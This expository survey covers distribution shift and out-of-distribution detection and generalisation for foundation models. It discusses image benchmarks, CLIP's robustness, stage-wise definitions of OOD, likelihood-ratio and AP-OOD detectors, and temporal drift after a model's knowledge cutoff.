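# Distribution shift for foundation models after the image benchmarks

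## Image benchmarks for distribution shift and what web-scale training changed

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Accuracy on held-out examples predicts accuracy in use only if those examples come from the same source as the data the model will be used on, and in practice they often do not. For example, a model that tested well can start making mistakes when a hospital replaces its scanner or a shop opens in a new country.

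In symbols, a model learns from pairs of an input x and a correct output y, drawn from a distribution p_train(x, y), and people then apply it to pairs drawn from p_test(x, y). Shift means that p_train ≠ p_test. A joint distribution factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the textbook kinds of shift differ in which factor moves:

- Covariate shift changes p(x) and leaves p(y|x) alone. A pedestrian detector learned from daytime footage and now runs at night. The people look different, but they are still people.
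- Label shift changes p(y) and leaves p(x|y) alone. Flu causes the same cough in July as in January, but far fewer coughing patients have flu, so a diagnostic model fitted in winter finds too much of it in summer.
- Concept shift changes p(y|x). A model that learned apartment rents in 2015 sees the same two-bedroom flat today and names a price no landlord would accept.

Real shifts usually mix these types. The image benchmarks below mostly test covariate shift, because an experimenter can alter a picture without changing its label.

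An input is out of distribution (OOD) if it is improbable under, or outside the range of, a stated reference distribution. One goal of research on such inputs is OOD detection, which means flagging them so that a person or a fallback system can take over. A separate goal is OOD generalisation, which means staying accurate on them. If a bird classifier trained on photographs receives a pencil sketch of a robin, answering "robin" is generalisation, and flagging the sketch as unlike the training photographs is detection. If the picture shows a teapot, only detection helps, because none of the classifier's possible answers is right.

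### Why shift counted as a safety problem

Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for practical safety research, put robustness to distributional shift on their list of five problems. The worry was silent failure more than lost accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cite that agenda and give the example of a medical model that diagnoses with high confidence when it should pass a hard case to a doctor. (A system can also stay competent under shift and pursue an unintended goal, which is goal misgeneralisation, but image classifiers hardly raise that problem.)

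A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. As a simple remedy, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated a low value for the largest of these probabilities as a sign of trouble. They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher value than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. For a network trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, with pictures of scenes as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 95%.

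The probabilities themselves were badly misleading. A network trained on handwritten digits assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%. Detection still worked on the noise (AUROC 90%) because real digits scored even higher. It worked much less well when the new data resembled the training data. The AUROC was 61% for a grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as hard to beat even five years later.

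For generalisation, the standard test became ImageNet-C. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, about 1.28 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to its validation images, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. For a classifier f and a corruption c they summed the error rates E over severities s and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

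CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, they found negligible change from AlexNet to ResNet.

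They also specified that networks should train on ImageNet or similar data and not on the corruptions themselves. Otherwise, a good score might only show that the network had trained on fog. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected naturally occurring shifts, such as tumour slides from a hospital absent from the training data. That design also depended on knowing what the model had been trained on.

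### CLIP and its apparent robustness

Foundation models removed that control. A foundation model trains on broad data, usually gathered from much of the web, and users then adapt or prompt it for many tasks. In pretraining, the model learns to predict this data, which for a language model typically means predicting the next piece of text. Post-training covers the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and behave well, usually with much smaller and more deliberately chosen datasets. A chat model therefore has at least two training distributions, and a request that is ordinary in one may be unusual in the other.

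CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, has only the first part. In training, it receives an image and 32,768 text snippets and learns to pick the snippet that accompanied the image online. To classify an image, a user writes each category as a caption ("a photo of a dog") and takes the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task.

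In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI reported that the model matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. On shifted versions of ImageNet, CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the shortfall between a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on the shifted sets. OpenAI suggested that earlier models had a larger gap because they were optimized for ImageNet specifically. To test this, it fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet labels. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 10% but did not improve its average performance on seven other datasets that measure robustness.

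But in the same announcement, OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP reached only 88% on handwritten digits, which a small network can learn almost perfectly and people classify with 99.75% accuracy. OpenAI's explanation was that CLIP generalises poorly to images its pretraining did not cover. If so, its robustness on shifted ImageNet sets might depend on pretraining having covered similar images.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: training set size, training distribution, language supervision during training, language at test time, and the training objective. The more diverse training distribution was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing. When they trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet images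 with their original captions, the models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) adds that CLIP's advantage is largely limited to naturally occurring shifts. On the benchmark's other shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

This shows that the training data matters, but not how. Diverse photographs might teach a model features that carry over to drawings, or the web data might simply have included drawings.

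### Training CLIP without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP's robustness depends on training images from the same domains as the test images. The experiment used LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs scraped from the web. An earlier study had deleted LAION images that closely resembled test images and found that CLIP remained robust, but this removed only near-duplicates. A test sketch of a violin may have no near-duplicate in the training set even though the set contains millions of other sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this domain contamination. They found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the near-duplicates were removed, about 11 million, were renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

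Their own filter sorted images by style. They first removed duplicates, which left about 200 million images, and hand-labelled 19,000 of these as natural, rendition or ambiguous, along with 12,000 from existing test sets. An image counted as natural if it kept fine-grained texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled web images and kept the best for each style, with thresholds set so that 98% of accepted validation images were classified correctly. Because the thresholds were so strict, the natural-image classifier found only about 41% of the natural images in the validation set. The filtering produced LAION-Natural, with roughly 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with roughly 16 million. They also filtered the test sets, since several mixed styles.

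They then trained CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural, on random samples of the same size from the unfiltered collection, and on mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the photographs. Average accuracy on the filtered test sets was as follows.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural, no renditions | 39.72% | 17.81% |
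| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of the unfiltered collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point and more than doubled accuracy on renditions. On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on photographs reached about 0.4 of the accuracy of the model trained on unfiltered data, and this ratio barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training gives an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation.

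The word is a little strong. An accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of categories, and in a further experiment, models that began with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so photographs do teach models something about drawings. But at 98% precision, LAION-Natural could still contain about a million images that aren't natural photographs, so the true accuracy of a model that has never seen a drawing may be even lower. The largest run was also much smaller than the training of OpenAI's CLIP, and applying the result to CLIP assumes that the flat trend continues at that scale. With those reservations, most of CLIP's skill with drawings seems to come from having seen drawings in training.

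OOD benchmarks were meant to predict how models perform on inputs that nobody thought to collect. All of this matters for that purpose, though not for someone who only wants to classify sketches.

ImageNet-C has the same problem. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures much like those in ImageNet-C. They designed six replacement corruptions meant to be too artificial to appear on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. On a standard measure of distance between the features of two image collections, the new images are about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

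Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and 19 people in a laboratory, on LAION-C. Accuracy varied widely among the models, but the best matched or beat the best human observers. The distance measure places LAION-C further out of distribution than ImageNet-C, though it doesn't prove that the training data contains nothing similar. Still, the models' success on bent-line pictures is hard to explain by their having seen many of them. Models evidently generalise to new distortions to some extent, which complicates the pessimistic reading, even though they generalise weakly from photographs to drawings.

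### What average scores hide

Benchmarks for shift also revealed a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. If this held everywhere, building better models would be enough to improve robustness. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern can be an effect of averaging.

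Researchers trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which out-of-distribution (OOD) examples each model got right, and searched for the subset with the lowest correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86 across all examples but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The likely cause is a spurious correlation, a cue that improves predictions at the training hospitals but worsens them elsewhere.

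The reversal persisted when Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, which suggests that it was not just a product of searching for bad subsets. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images gave one near zero, so the method was not just collecting hard or mislabelled images. The size of the effect varies. In one dataset of objects in different artistic styles, only about 6% of the images showed a clear reversal.

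The pattern did not hold for zero-shot use of vision-language models, which take images and text together. Their accuracy on the selected subsets still rose with in-distribution accuracy, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not count this as robustness because nobody outside the developers can tell whether the models trained on either set of images. If they trained on neither, both sets are OOD. They may also have trained on both, since many of the datasets are public.

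Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tested such models directly. They took everyday and street-scene photographs with labelled objects and had two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each label fitted its image. A pair was flagged if its score was very low or another label outscored the true one. The "hard" set contains the pairs that both models flagged. The object in these pairs is typically common but peripheral to the scene, or has an unusual form. The tested models then answer a yes-or-no question about whether the image contains the object, in both a positive and a negative version, so guessing yields 50%.

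GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91.95% on ordinary pairs and 65.13% on hard ones. Google's Gemini fell from 91.12% to 63.54%. Some small open models mostly missed the objects. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, for example, found 84% of those present in ordinary pairs and 41% in hard ones. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy to 73.45% on the hard set but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy even on ordinary pairs.

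These numbers show that the tested models, all well behind those of late 2026, shared weaknesses with CLIP and BLIP-2. It is less clear whether the pictures are OOD. Lin and colleagues selected them for low scores from other models, so some loss of accuracy was almost certain. For open models, they estimated the overlap with training data and found it negligible. They could not inspect the training data of closed models, so they inferred from the drop in accuracy that the pictures were OOD. This makes the claim that "models fail on OOD images" partly true by definition.

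### No clear outside, and no list of contents

Two difficulties lie behind this, and neither is specific to images. First, a web-scale training set is so broad that it is hard to say what lies outside it. By the strict filter of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, so it was nearly right to say that a sketch lay outside the training data. For LAION the figure is at least 7.9%, and a large additional group is ambiguous. Second, a model that accepts any phrase as a label has no fixed list of classes, as Lin and colleagues point out, so classes don't provide a clear boundary either. This is one reason for newer definitions of OOD that do not depend on a list of classes.

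The other difficulty is that outsiders often cannot inspect the training data. The LAION experiments were possible because LAION is public. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) warns that readers therefore have to trust the company's own analysis of overlap between training and test images. Most leading vision-language models are closed, or publish their parameters but not their data. When such a model answers correctly on an unusual input, it may have generalised or recalled something from training, and a wrong answer does not show that the input was absent from the training data.

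## What "out of distribution" can mean for a model trained on the web

In 2023, researchers could still build a shift benchmark for text in the same way as the image benchmarks, by fixing a training set and testing on different data. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets covering five language tasks. Each task has one training dataset and three test datasets from other sources.

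Yuan and colleagues complained that the supposedly shifted data in earlier suites often hardly differed from the original data. In sentiment analysis, where a model labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, a popular pairing was IMDb and SST, which both consist of film reviews. To choose better test sets, they trained an older language model, T5-large, on Amazon product reviews and tried it on the candidates. It scored 90.94% on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.69% on IMDb, so its score didn't drop when it moved from products to films, helped by IMDb having no neutral reviews. It scored 49.90% on a set of tweets and 47.38% on DynaSent, which includes sentences written to fool a model. They kept sets with dissimilar text and large drops in score. Picking test data by how badly a model does on it is circular, as it was in OODBench, but here the reference data was at least known to be Amazon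 reviews.

Results on the BOSS benchmark gave mixed support to "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models with higher accuracy on the training source also do better under shift. The pattern held in sentiment analysis. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy under shift first fell and then rose as accuracy on the training source increased. On one set of adversarially altered toxic comments, it fell throughout. None of five standard robustness methods consistently beat plain fine-tuning.

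Yuan and colleagues then ran the same tests on large general models. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with instructions but no examples, scored 74.46% on DynaSent against 47.38% for the fine-tuned model, and 85.63% on Amazon reviews against 90.94%. At picking out names from text, the small fine-tuned model stayed ahead even on all three shifted sets. The DynaSent result raises the same doubt as CLIP's scores about whether it shows robustness. Yuan and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which of the 20 datasets are OOD for such models, which means the test design doesn't work for them. The only shift they regard as confirmed is time, meaning text published after the training data ends. Some later work simply assumes that its datasets are OOD, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) does explicitly for the models it tests.

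### The argument that the label is empty

This difficulty suggests a general argument that "out of distribution" has become ill-posed:

1. An input can only be OOD relative to some reference distribution.
2. For a web-trained model the reference is the pretraining data, which outsiders do not know, or which covers nearly everything.
3. So calling an input OOD says nothing about such a model.

Parts of this argument are common in the literature. Lin and colleagues, for example, hold that the boundary between in and out of distribution becomes ill-defined at web scale. But each step of the argument is open to objection, and the conclusion is too strong.

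The hardest requirement to avoid is a reference distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) still relies on one, although it looks for unfamiliarity inside the model instead of in the data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a short list of active features. An input gets a high score if the autoencoder reconstructs its activations poorly, or if the input switches on features that are usually off. Both criteria depend on the autoencoder's own training set. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that set was a collection of chat conversations, not Llama's pretraining data, so the reference distribution may not be the one users have in mind.

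An argument that rests on not knowing the pretraining data is weaker than it looks, because the distribution exists whether or not outsiders can inspect it. Sometimes they can, as with LAION, and researchers can also train a model on data they control. Suresh and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on machine-written children's stories that they expected to contain no spelling mistakes, so a misspelt story was OOD by construction. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the model.

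Whether pretraining covers nearly everything depends on how finely one describes an input. Almost any thirty-word prompt is new as an exact string, but its topic almost never is. Between these extremes are properties such as format, language, length and available tools, some of which may be common in the training data and others rare. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes the pretraining distribution as a mixture of sources, P_pre = Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ, where αⱼ is the share of source j. Adding sources widens coverage, but the prompt style, tool interface or scoring rule can still differ when the model is used. A source's share can also be so small that the model learns very little from it.

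People often apply the label without checking any of this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier as an example of an OOD prompt, which "may be unlikely in the training data". The riddle is old, and the web probably has many copies of it. Suresh and colleagues also use the label for questions with typos. They put typos into 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.01%, GPT-4o mini's from 82.10% to 74.85%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, from 91.26% to 86.45%. The label fits the model trained on clean stories, but it is doubtful for these three because web text is full of misspellings. Misspelt exam questions may be rare, but nobody has shown this, and the typos lowered accuracy whether or not the questions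 were OOD.

The argument shows only that "OOD" means very little for a web-trained model unless the reference distribution is stated. A claim that states one may be true, false or impossible for an outsider to check.

### Four kinds of outside

Even when the reference distribution is named, data can lie outside it in different ways. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the usual definition, under which any data from a different distribution counts. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. If the share of one-star reviews on a website rises from 10% to 30%, the distribution has changed, even though every review is of a familiar kind. The definition also does not specify how the new data relate to the old, so people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

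Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types instead. For a sentiment model fitted to English product reviews, they might look like this:

- Transformed distributions: the same reviews after some operation, such as swapping letters or translating them into German and back.
- Related distributions: film reviews or tweets about films, which come from another source but still express opinions.
- Complement distributions: whatever is not a product review, such as a tax form, for which no label is right.
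- Synthetic distributions: text that someone makes up for the test, such as reviews built from invented words.

A spelling corrector would help with swapped letters but not with tax forms. Complement shift, where the test text is unlike anything in the training data, is difficult to study in a web-trained model because text unlike anything on the web is hard to find. Transformed text is easier to work with because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, even when the pretraining data is secret.

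Two mathematical results show why a researcher has to say what inputs outside the training distribution are like. In the first, on generalisation, Zhao considers a set A of inputs that never occurs in training but does occur in use. Two labelling rules that agree everywhere outside A and give opposite answers inside it produce identical training data. Any learner therefore learns the same model from both, and for at least one rule that model is wrong on much of A. The second result is about detection. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which out-distributions matter. Roughly, whatever region of inputs a detector accepts, some out-distribution lies inside it.

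### A reference for each stage of training

A chat model has several training distributions, so the reference distribution is ambiguous even for someone with full access. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining out of distribution (OOD) relative to training stages. Each of the K stages has its own distribution D⁽ᵏ⁾. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under D⁽ᵏ⁾ in some specified sense, for instance if its probability is below a threshold τₖ. It is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD with respect to at least one stage that matters for the task.

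They also classify each stage's distribution by how observable it is. A distribution is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. The pretraining distributions of commercial models are usually partially observable or unobservable.

Wang and colleagues mention a coding instruction in an unusual format. As a hypothetical example, a company's software might send an XML bug report to request a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order. The report's last field is blank, and the model should fill it with the code and nothing else.

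- Relative to pretraining, the request is ordinary. The web has countless versions of this function and plenty of XML.
- Relative to instruction tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses, it may be far outside. If most of those instructions were plain sentences, the model may comment on the bug report, or carry on with another one, and never write the function.
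- Relative to later post-training on human preferences, the odd part is the required answer. If raters mostly compared chatty replies with explanations, the model may add a friendly sentence that the company's software cannot parse.
- Relative to fine-tuning on the company's own forms, if anyone did that, the request is ordinary again.

A quick check is to ask the model for the same function in plain English. If it now writes the function, it had the knowledge and the format caused the failure. Wang and colleagues call this an instruction-following failure, as opposed to a knowledge failure, and the remedy is practice with the format rather than more training on Python. By contrast, a plain-English question about a software library released last week has a familiar form, but the model lacks the facts, so retrieval would help. The check shows that the format affects whether the model succeeds,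 but only examining the instruction-tuning data could show that such formats were rare there.

The definition improves on a single reference, but it has two weaknesses. First, instruction-tuning sets are small next to the web and the thresholds are free to choose, so someone could find a stage for which almost any request is improbable. Everything would then count as OOD, and the label would be uninformative. Second, the definition applies only to inputs, but in preference training the model's answers can drift out of distribution while the inputs stay the same. Zhao gives length as an example. If raters preferred detailed answers because the short ones left things out, a reward model (which predicts the raters' preferences) may learn to favour length. Optimising against it then produces answers longer than any the raters judged, for which its scores are unreliable.

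### The parameter coverage ceiling

Wang and colleagues also claim that some inputs lie beyond any adjustment of the model. Let θ be the model's parameters, and let Θ be the set of parameter settings that practical adjustment can reach from θ. The reachable inputs, for an error tolerance ε, are

R_ε(Θ) = {x : some θ′ in Θ has expected loss at most ε on x}.

The edge of this set is the "parameter coverage ceiling". They place an input beyond it if the input needs information found neither in the parameters nor in the data available for adjustment, or if it needs more exact computation than the parameters can deliver, as multi-digit arithmetic does. Their abstract describes this as proved, but the body of the paper contains a sketch of the argument, and they acknowledge there that a rigorous version would have to define "feasible" more precisely.

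The part about information is right, though nearly true by definition. Adjusting a model can't give it last night's football score if the adjustment data lacks the score. Fine-tuning the model on this morning's newspaper changes what Θ contains, so the input is no longer out of reach.

The part about computation is dated. Its empirical support is a 2023 paper on the transformers of that time, and it also appeals generally to theoretical limits on networks of fixed depth. Those limits apply to a model that must produce its answer in one pass, but a reasoning model can write out intermediate steps and read them back. Wang and colleagues use the example of multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, which by the school method takes 400 single-digit products and some addition. This is tedious but feasible for a model that can write out its steps. Counting the letters in words, which models were notorious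 for getting wrong, provides related evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* observes that reasoning models now do this correctly, and takes this as a sign that the earlier errors owed more to poor models than to distribution shift.

How strategies are classified also matters here, because Wang and colleagues count step-by-step decomposition as "agentic" even though it needs nothing outside the model. This leaves the modest claim that any model with a limited number of steps will be unable to complete some long calculations, and that a calculator is more reliable and uses less compute even for much shorter ones.

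Their next proposition is that external tools extend the reachable set. If R_ext is the set of inputs that some sequence of tool calls can handle, the new set is R_ε(Θ) ∪ R_ext. This set cannot be smaller than R_ε(Θ), and it is larger whenever the tools supply something the parameters lack. Wang and colleagues call this "tautological by design" and say the substance lies in the choice of tools. They are right, because the union only describes what some sequence of calls could achieve. A real system has to choose the sequence, and if it retrieves the wrong document, it can fail on a question the model would have answered without tools. They acknowledge this in their replies to objections.

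### Detection with a narrow reference

Someone who has fine-tuned a model for one job and has the fine-tuning data does not face these problems. That person knows the reference distribution and may reasonably want a warning when a text falls outside it.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines OOD inputs as {x : p_ID(x) < ε}, where p_ID is the distribution of familiar data and ε is a density threshold. The obvious way to detect them is to fit a model to familiar data and flag inputs to which it assigns low probability, but fitted models sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. One explanation is that the most probable inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but actual sequences almost always have about 600 heads. Zhang and colleagues instead argue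 that the fitted models estimate the probabilities badly.

A likelihood ratio avoids relying on one raw probability. The detector compares a fine-tuned language model with the pretrained model it came from:

r(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x).

Suppose the fine-tuning data consists of insurance claims. "Thank you for your help" is probable under both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, so the ratio stays near zero. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a description of a dented bumper and lowers that of a soup recipe. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, attribute the method's success to how much the pretrained model has already learned about other text. The pretrained model in effect serves as the out-distribution, which supplies the assumption that the impossibility result requires. For this reason, Zhang and Wischik argue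 in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection* that the ratio is a principled method rather than a patch. The breadth of web data also becomes an advantage, because broader pretraining makes the model a better stand-in for text outside the fine-tuning data.

Other detectors use a model's confidence or its internal features, as the softmax baseline does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises this whole family. Zhao points out that a softmax score only compares the known labels with one another, so an input can score high without fitting any of them.

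AP-OOD, by Hofmann and colleagues, is a feature-based method. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Earlier detectors averaged these vectors over the whole text and measured the distance from the training data's average, but averaging can hide an anomaly. In a toy example, familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0). AP-OOD instead takes a weighted average, weighting each token vector z in proportion to exp(β w·z) for a learned direction w. If w points towards (1, 1), the weighted average is near (1, 1) for familiar texts and still near (0, 0) for unfamiliar ones. Setting β to zero restores the plain average. The full method sums the squared distances over many such directions.

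The main test used a summarisation model trained on XSUM, a set of BBC news articles. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that summarisers trained on BBC text often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar texts that each detector let through when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The first detector uses the plain average, and Deep SVDD is an earlier neural method.

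| Source of unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis distance on averages | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 92.16 | 74.20 | 12.88 |
| Newsroom (news articles) | 64.02 | 36.05 | 5.78 |
| Reddit posts | 2.43 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Samsum (chat dialogues) | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 39.69 | 27.84 | 4.67 |

Any of the three can tell a Reddit post from a BBC article, so the gain is in telling one publisher's news from another's. For English-to-French translation, AP-OOD only lowered the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed from 77.08% to 70.37%. These scores also measure whether a detector recognises a foreign source, not whether the model would have failed on it. A detector that rejects every CNN article will reject some that the model could have summarised well. For large general models, Hofmann and colleagues see the obstacles already described, namely that the training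 data is secret and broad and that training has several phases.

### Reference, change and harm

Anyone who blames a failure on distribution shift should be able to name the reference distribution, what changed relative to it, and the resulting harm. The same applies to failures blamed on newer notions such as temporal drift and prompt sensitivity.

The summariser with the CNN article meets this standard. Its reference is a set of BBC articles, the publisher changed, and the reader got a copyright notice instead of a summary. The misspelt exam questions only partly meet it. The spelling changed and accuracy fell, but the reference would have to be something like cleanly typed exam questions, and it is unknown whether the models trained mostly on those. If a model fails on a question as often as on similar questions from its training data, the cause is the question's difficulty rather than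 any change from the reference.

Different harms call for different remedies. If the model gets a sum wrong, it may need a better method or a calculator. If it confidently invents a citation, it should have abstained. If an agent competently carries out a request that the same model would refuse in chat, the model still has its abilities but fails to refuse.

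## Text and facts from after the training data ends

Yuan and colleagues regard time as the only confirmed shift for web-trained models. A model that finished training in June cannot have trained on an article published that July. The relevant date is the knowledge cutoff, the latest date that the training data substantially represents. Temporal drift is change over time in text, facts or users that makes a fixed model's training data less representative.

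Text, facts and test scores go out of date separately. Language models predict newer text less accurately because people write about new subjects in new words. After a city elects a new mayor, a model still names the old one, and it can make this mistake even when it predicts the prose of a new report quite well. A model's average score on questions from past years may be a poor guide to how it will do on next year's, even if all the past questions are older than the training cutoff.

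### Predicting later text

Temporal generalisation means doing well on data from after the training period. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it with perplexity, the usual score for next-word prediction:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here w₁ to w_N are the words of the test text. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

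One study trained pairs of language models with 287 million parameters each. The time-stratified model in each pair trained on documents up to September 2017. The control model trained on the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019, as in a random split of a dataset. Both then predicted the same test documents from 2018 and 2019, which neither had seen.

| Test documents | Control | Time-stratified | Increase | Share of control training data from the test period |
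|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (news) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews (a larger news collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The penalty is largest on CustomNews, where more than a third of the control model's training data came from the test period. The 16% therefore partly measures how much a random split improves a model's score by letting it train on other reports of the events in the test.

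The penalty also grew as the test documents got newer. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the two models on the same month, because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity anyway. Predictions of proper nouns and numbers worsened fastest, and performance fell faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Making the model larger did not remove the problem, and a smaller model trained on recent data could beat one 60% larger trained without it.

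The averages greatly understate the damage, because most words in a news report are not new. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 "emerging new words", which appeared at least 50 times in the test set and were absent or at least five times rarer in training. One is "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The time-stratified model's perplexity was 110 on these words, against 22 overall. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still within the stretch of text the model could look back on, and above 2,700 if it was not. The model could copy a word it had barely seen in training if the word appeared in that stretch of text, and retrieval depends on this ability.

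Lazaridou and colleagues also continued training the model on the new text as it arrived, a few steps at a time. This lowered perplexity on the new words from 110 to 66 but overall perplexity only from 22.45 to 22.17.

### Excess loss between years

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a finer version of this experiment on three modern web collections, all derived from the Common Crawl archive and together covering 2013 to 2025. For each collection they trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year's data, always with the same amount of text, and tested every model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

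ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Excess loss is the older model's loss on text from the test year minus the loss of a model trained on text from that year. If a 2015 model has a loss of 3.1 on text from 2020 and a 2020 model has a loss of 3.0 on the same text, the excess loss is 0.1. If text from 2020 were just harder to predict, both losses would rise and the difference would stay about the same.

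In all three collections, excess loss was lowest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between s and t, so a model gets worse gradually after its cutoff. A model trained on an earlier year also did worse on a later year than a model trained on the later year did on the earlier one. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to time running in one direction. A likely mechanism is that a 2020 crawl still contains old pages and new pages about old events, while a 2015 crawl contains nothing about 2020. Deployment involves the worse direction, because a deployed model has to handle text written after its training data ends.

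The experiment's reference distribution is specified exactly, which is rare in claims about shift in web-trained models. But the pages crawled in a given year don't exactly represent what was written that year. The sharpest change in all three collections came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of distinct websites doubled or tripled, so some of the measured drift reflects a change in what the archive collected. The estimated share of AI-written text also rises steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although the drift began long before.

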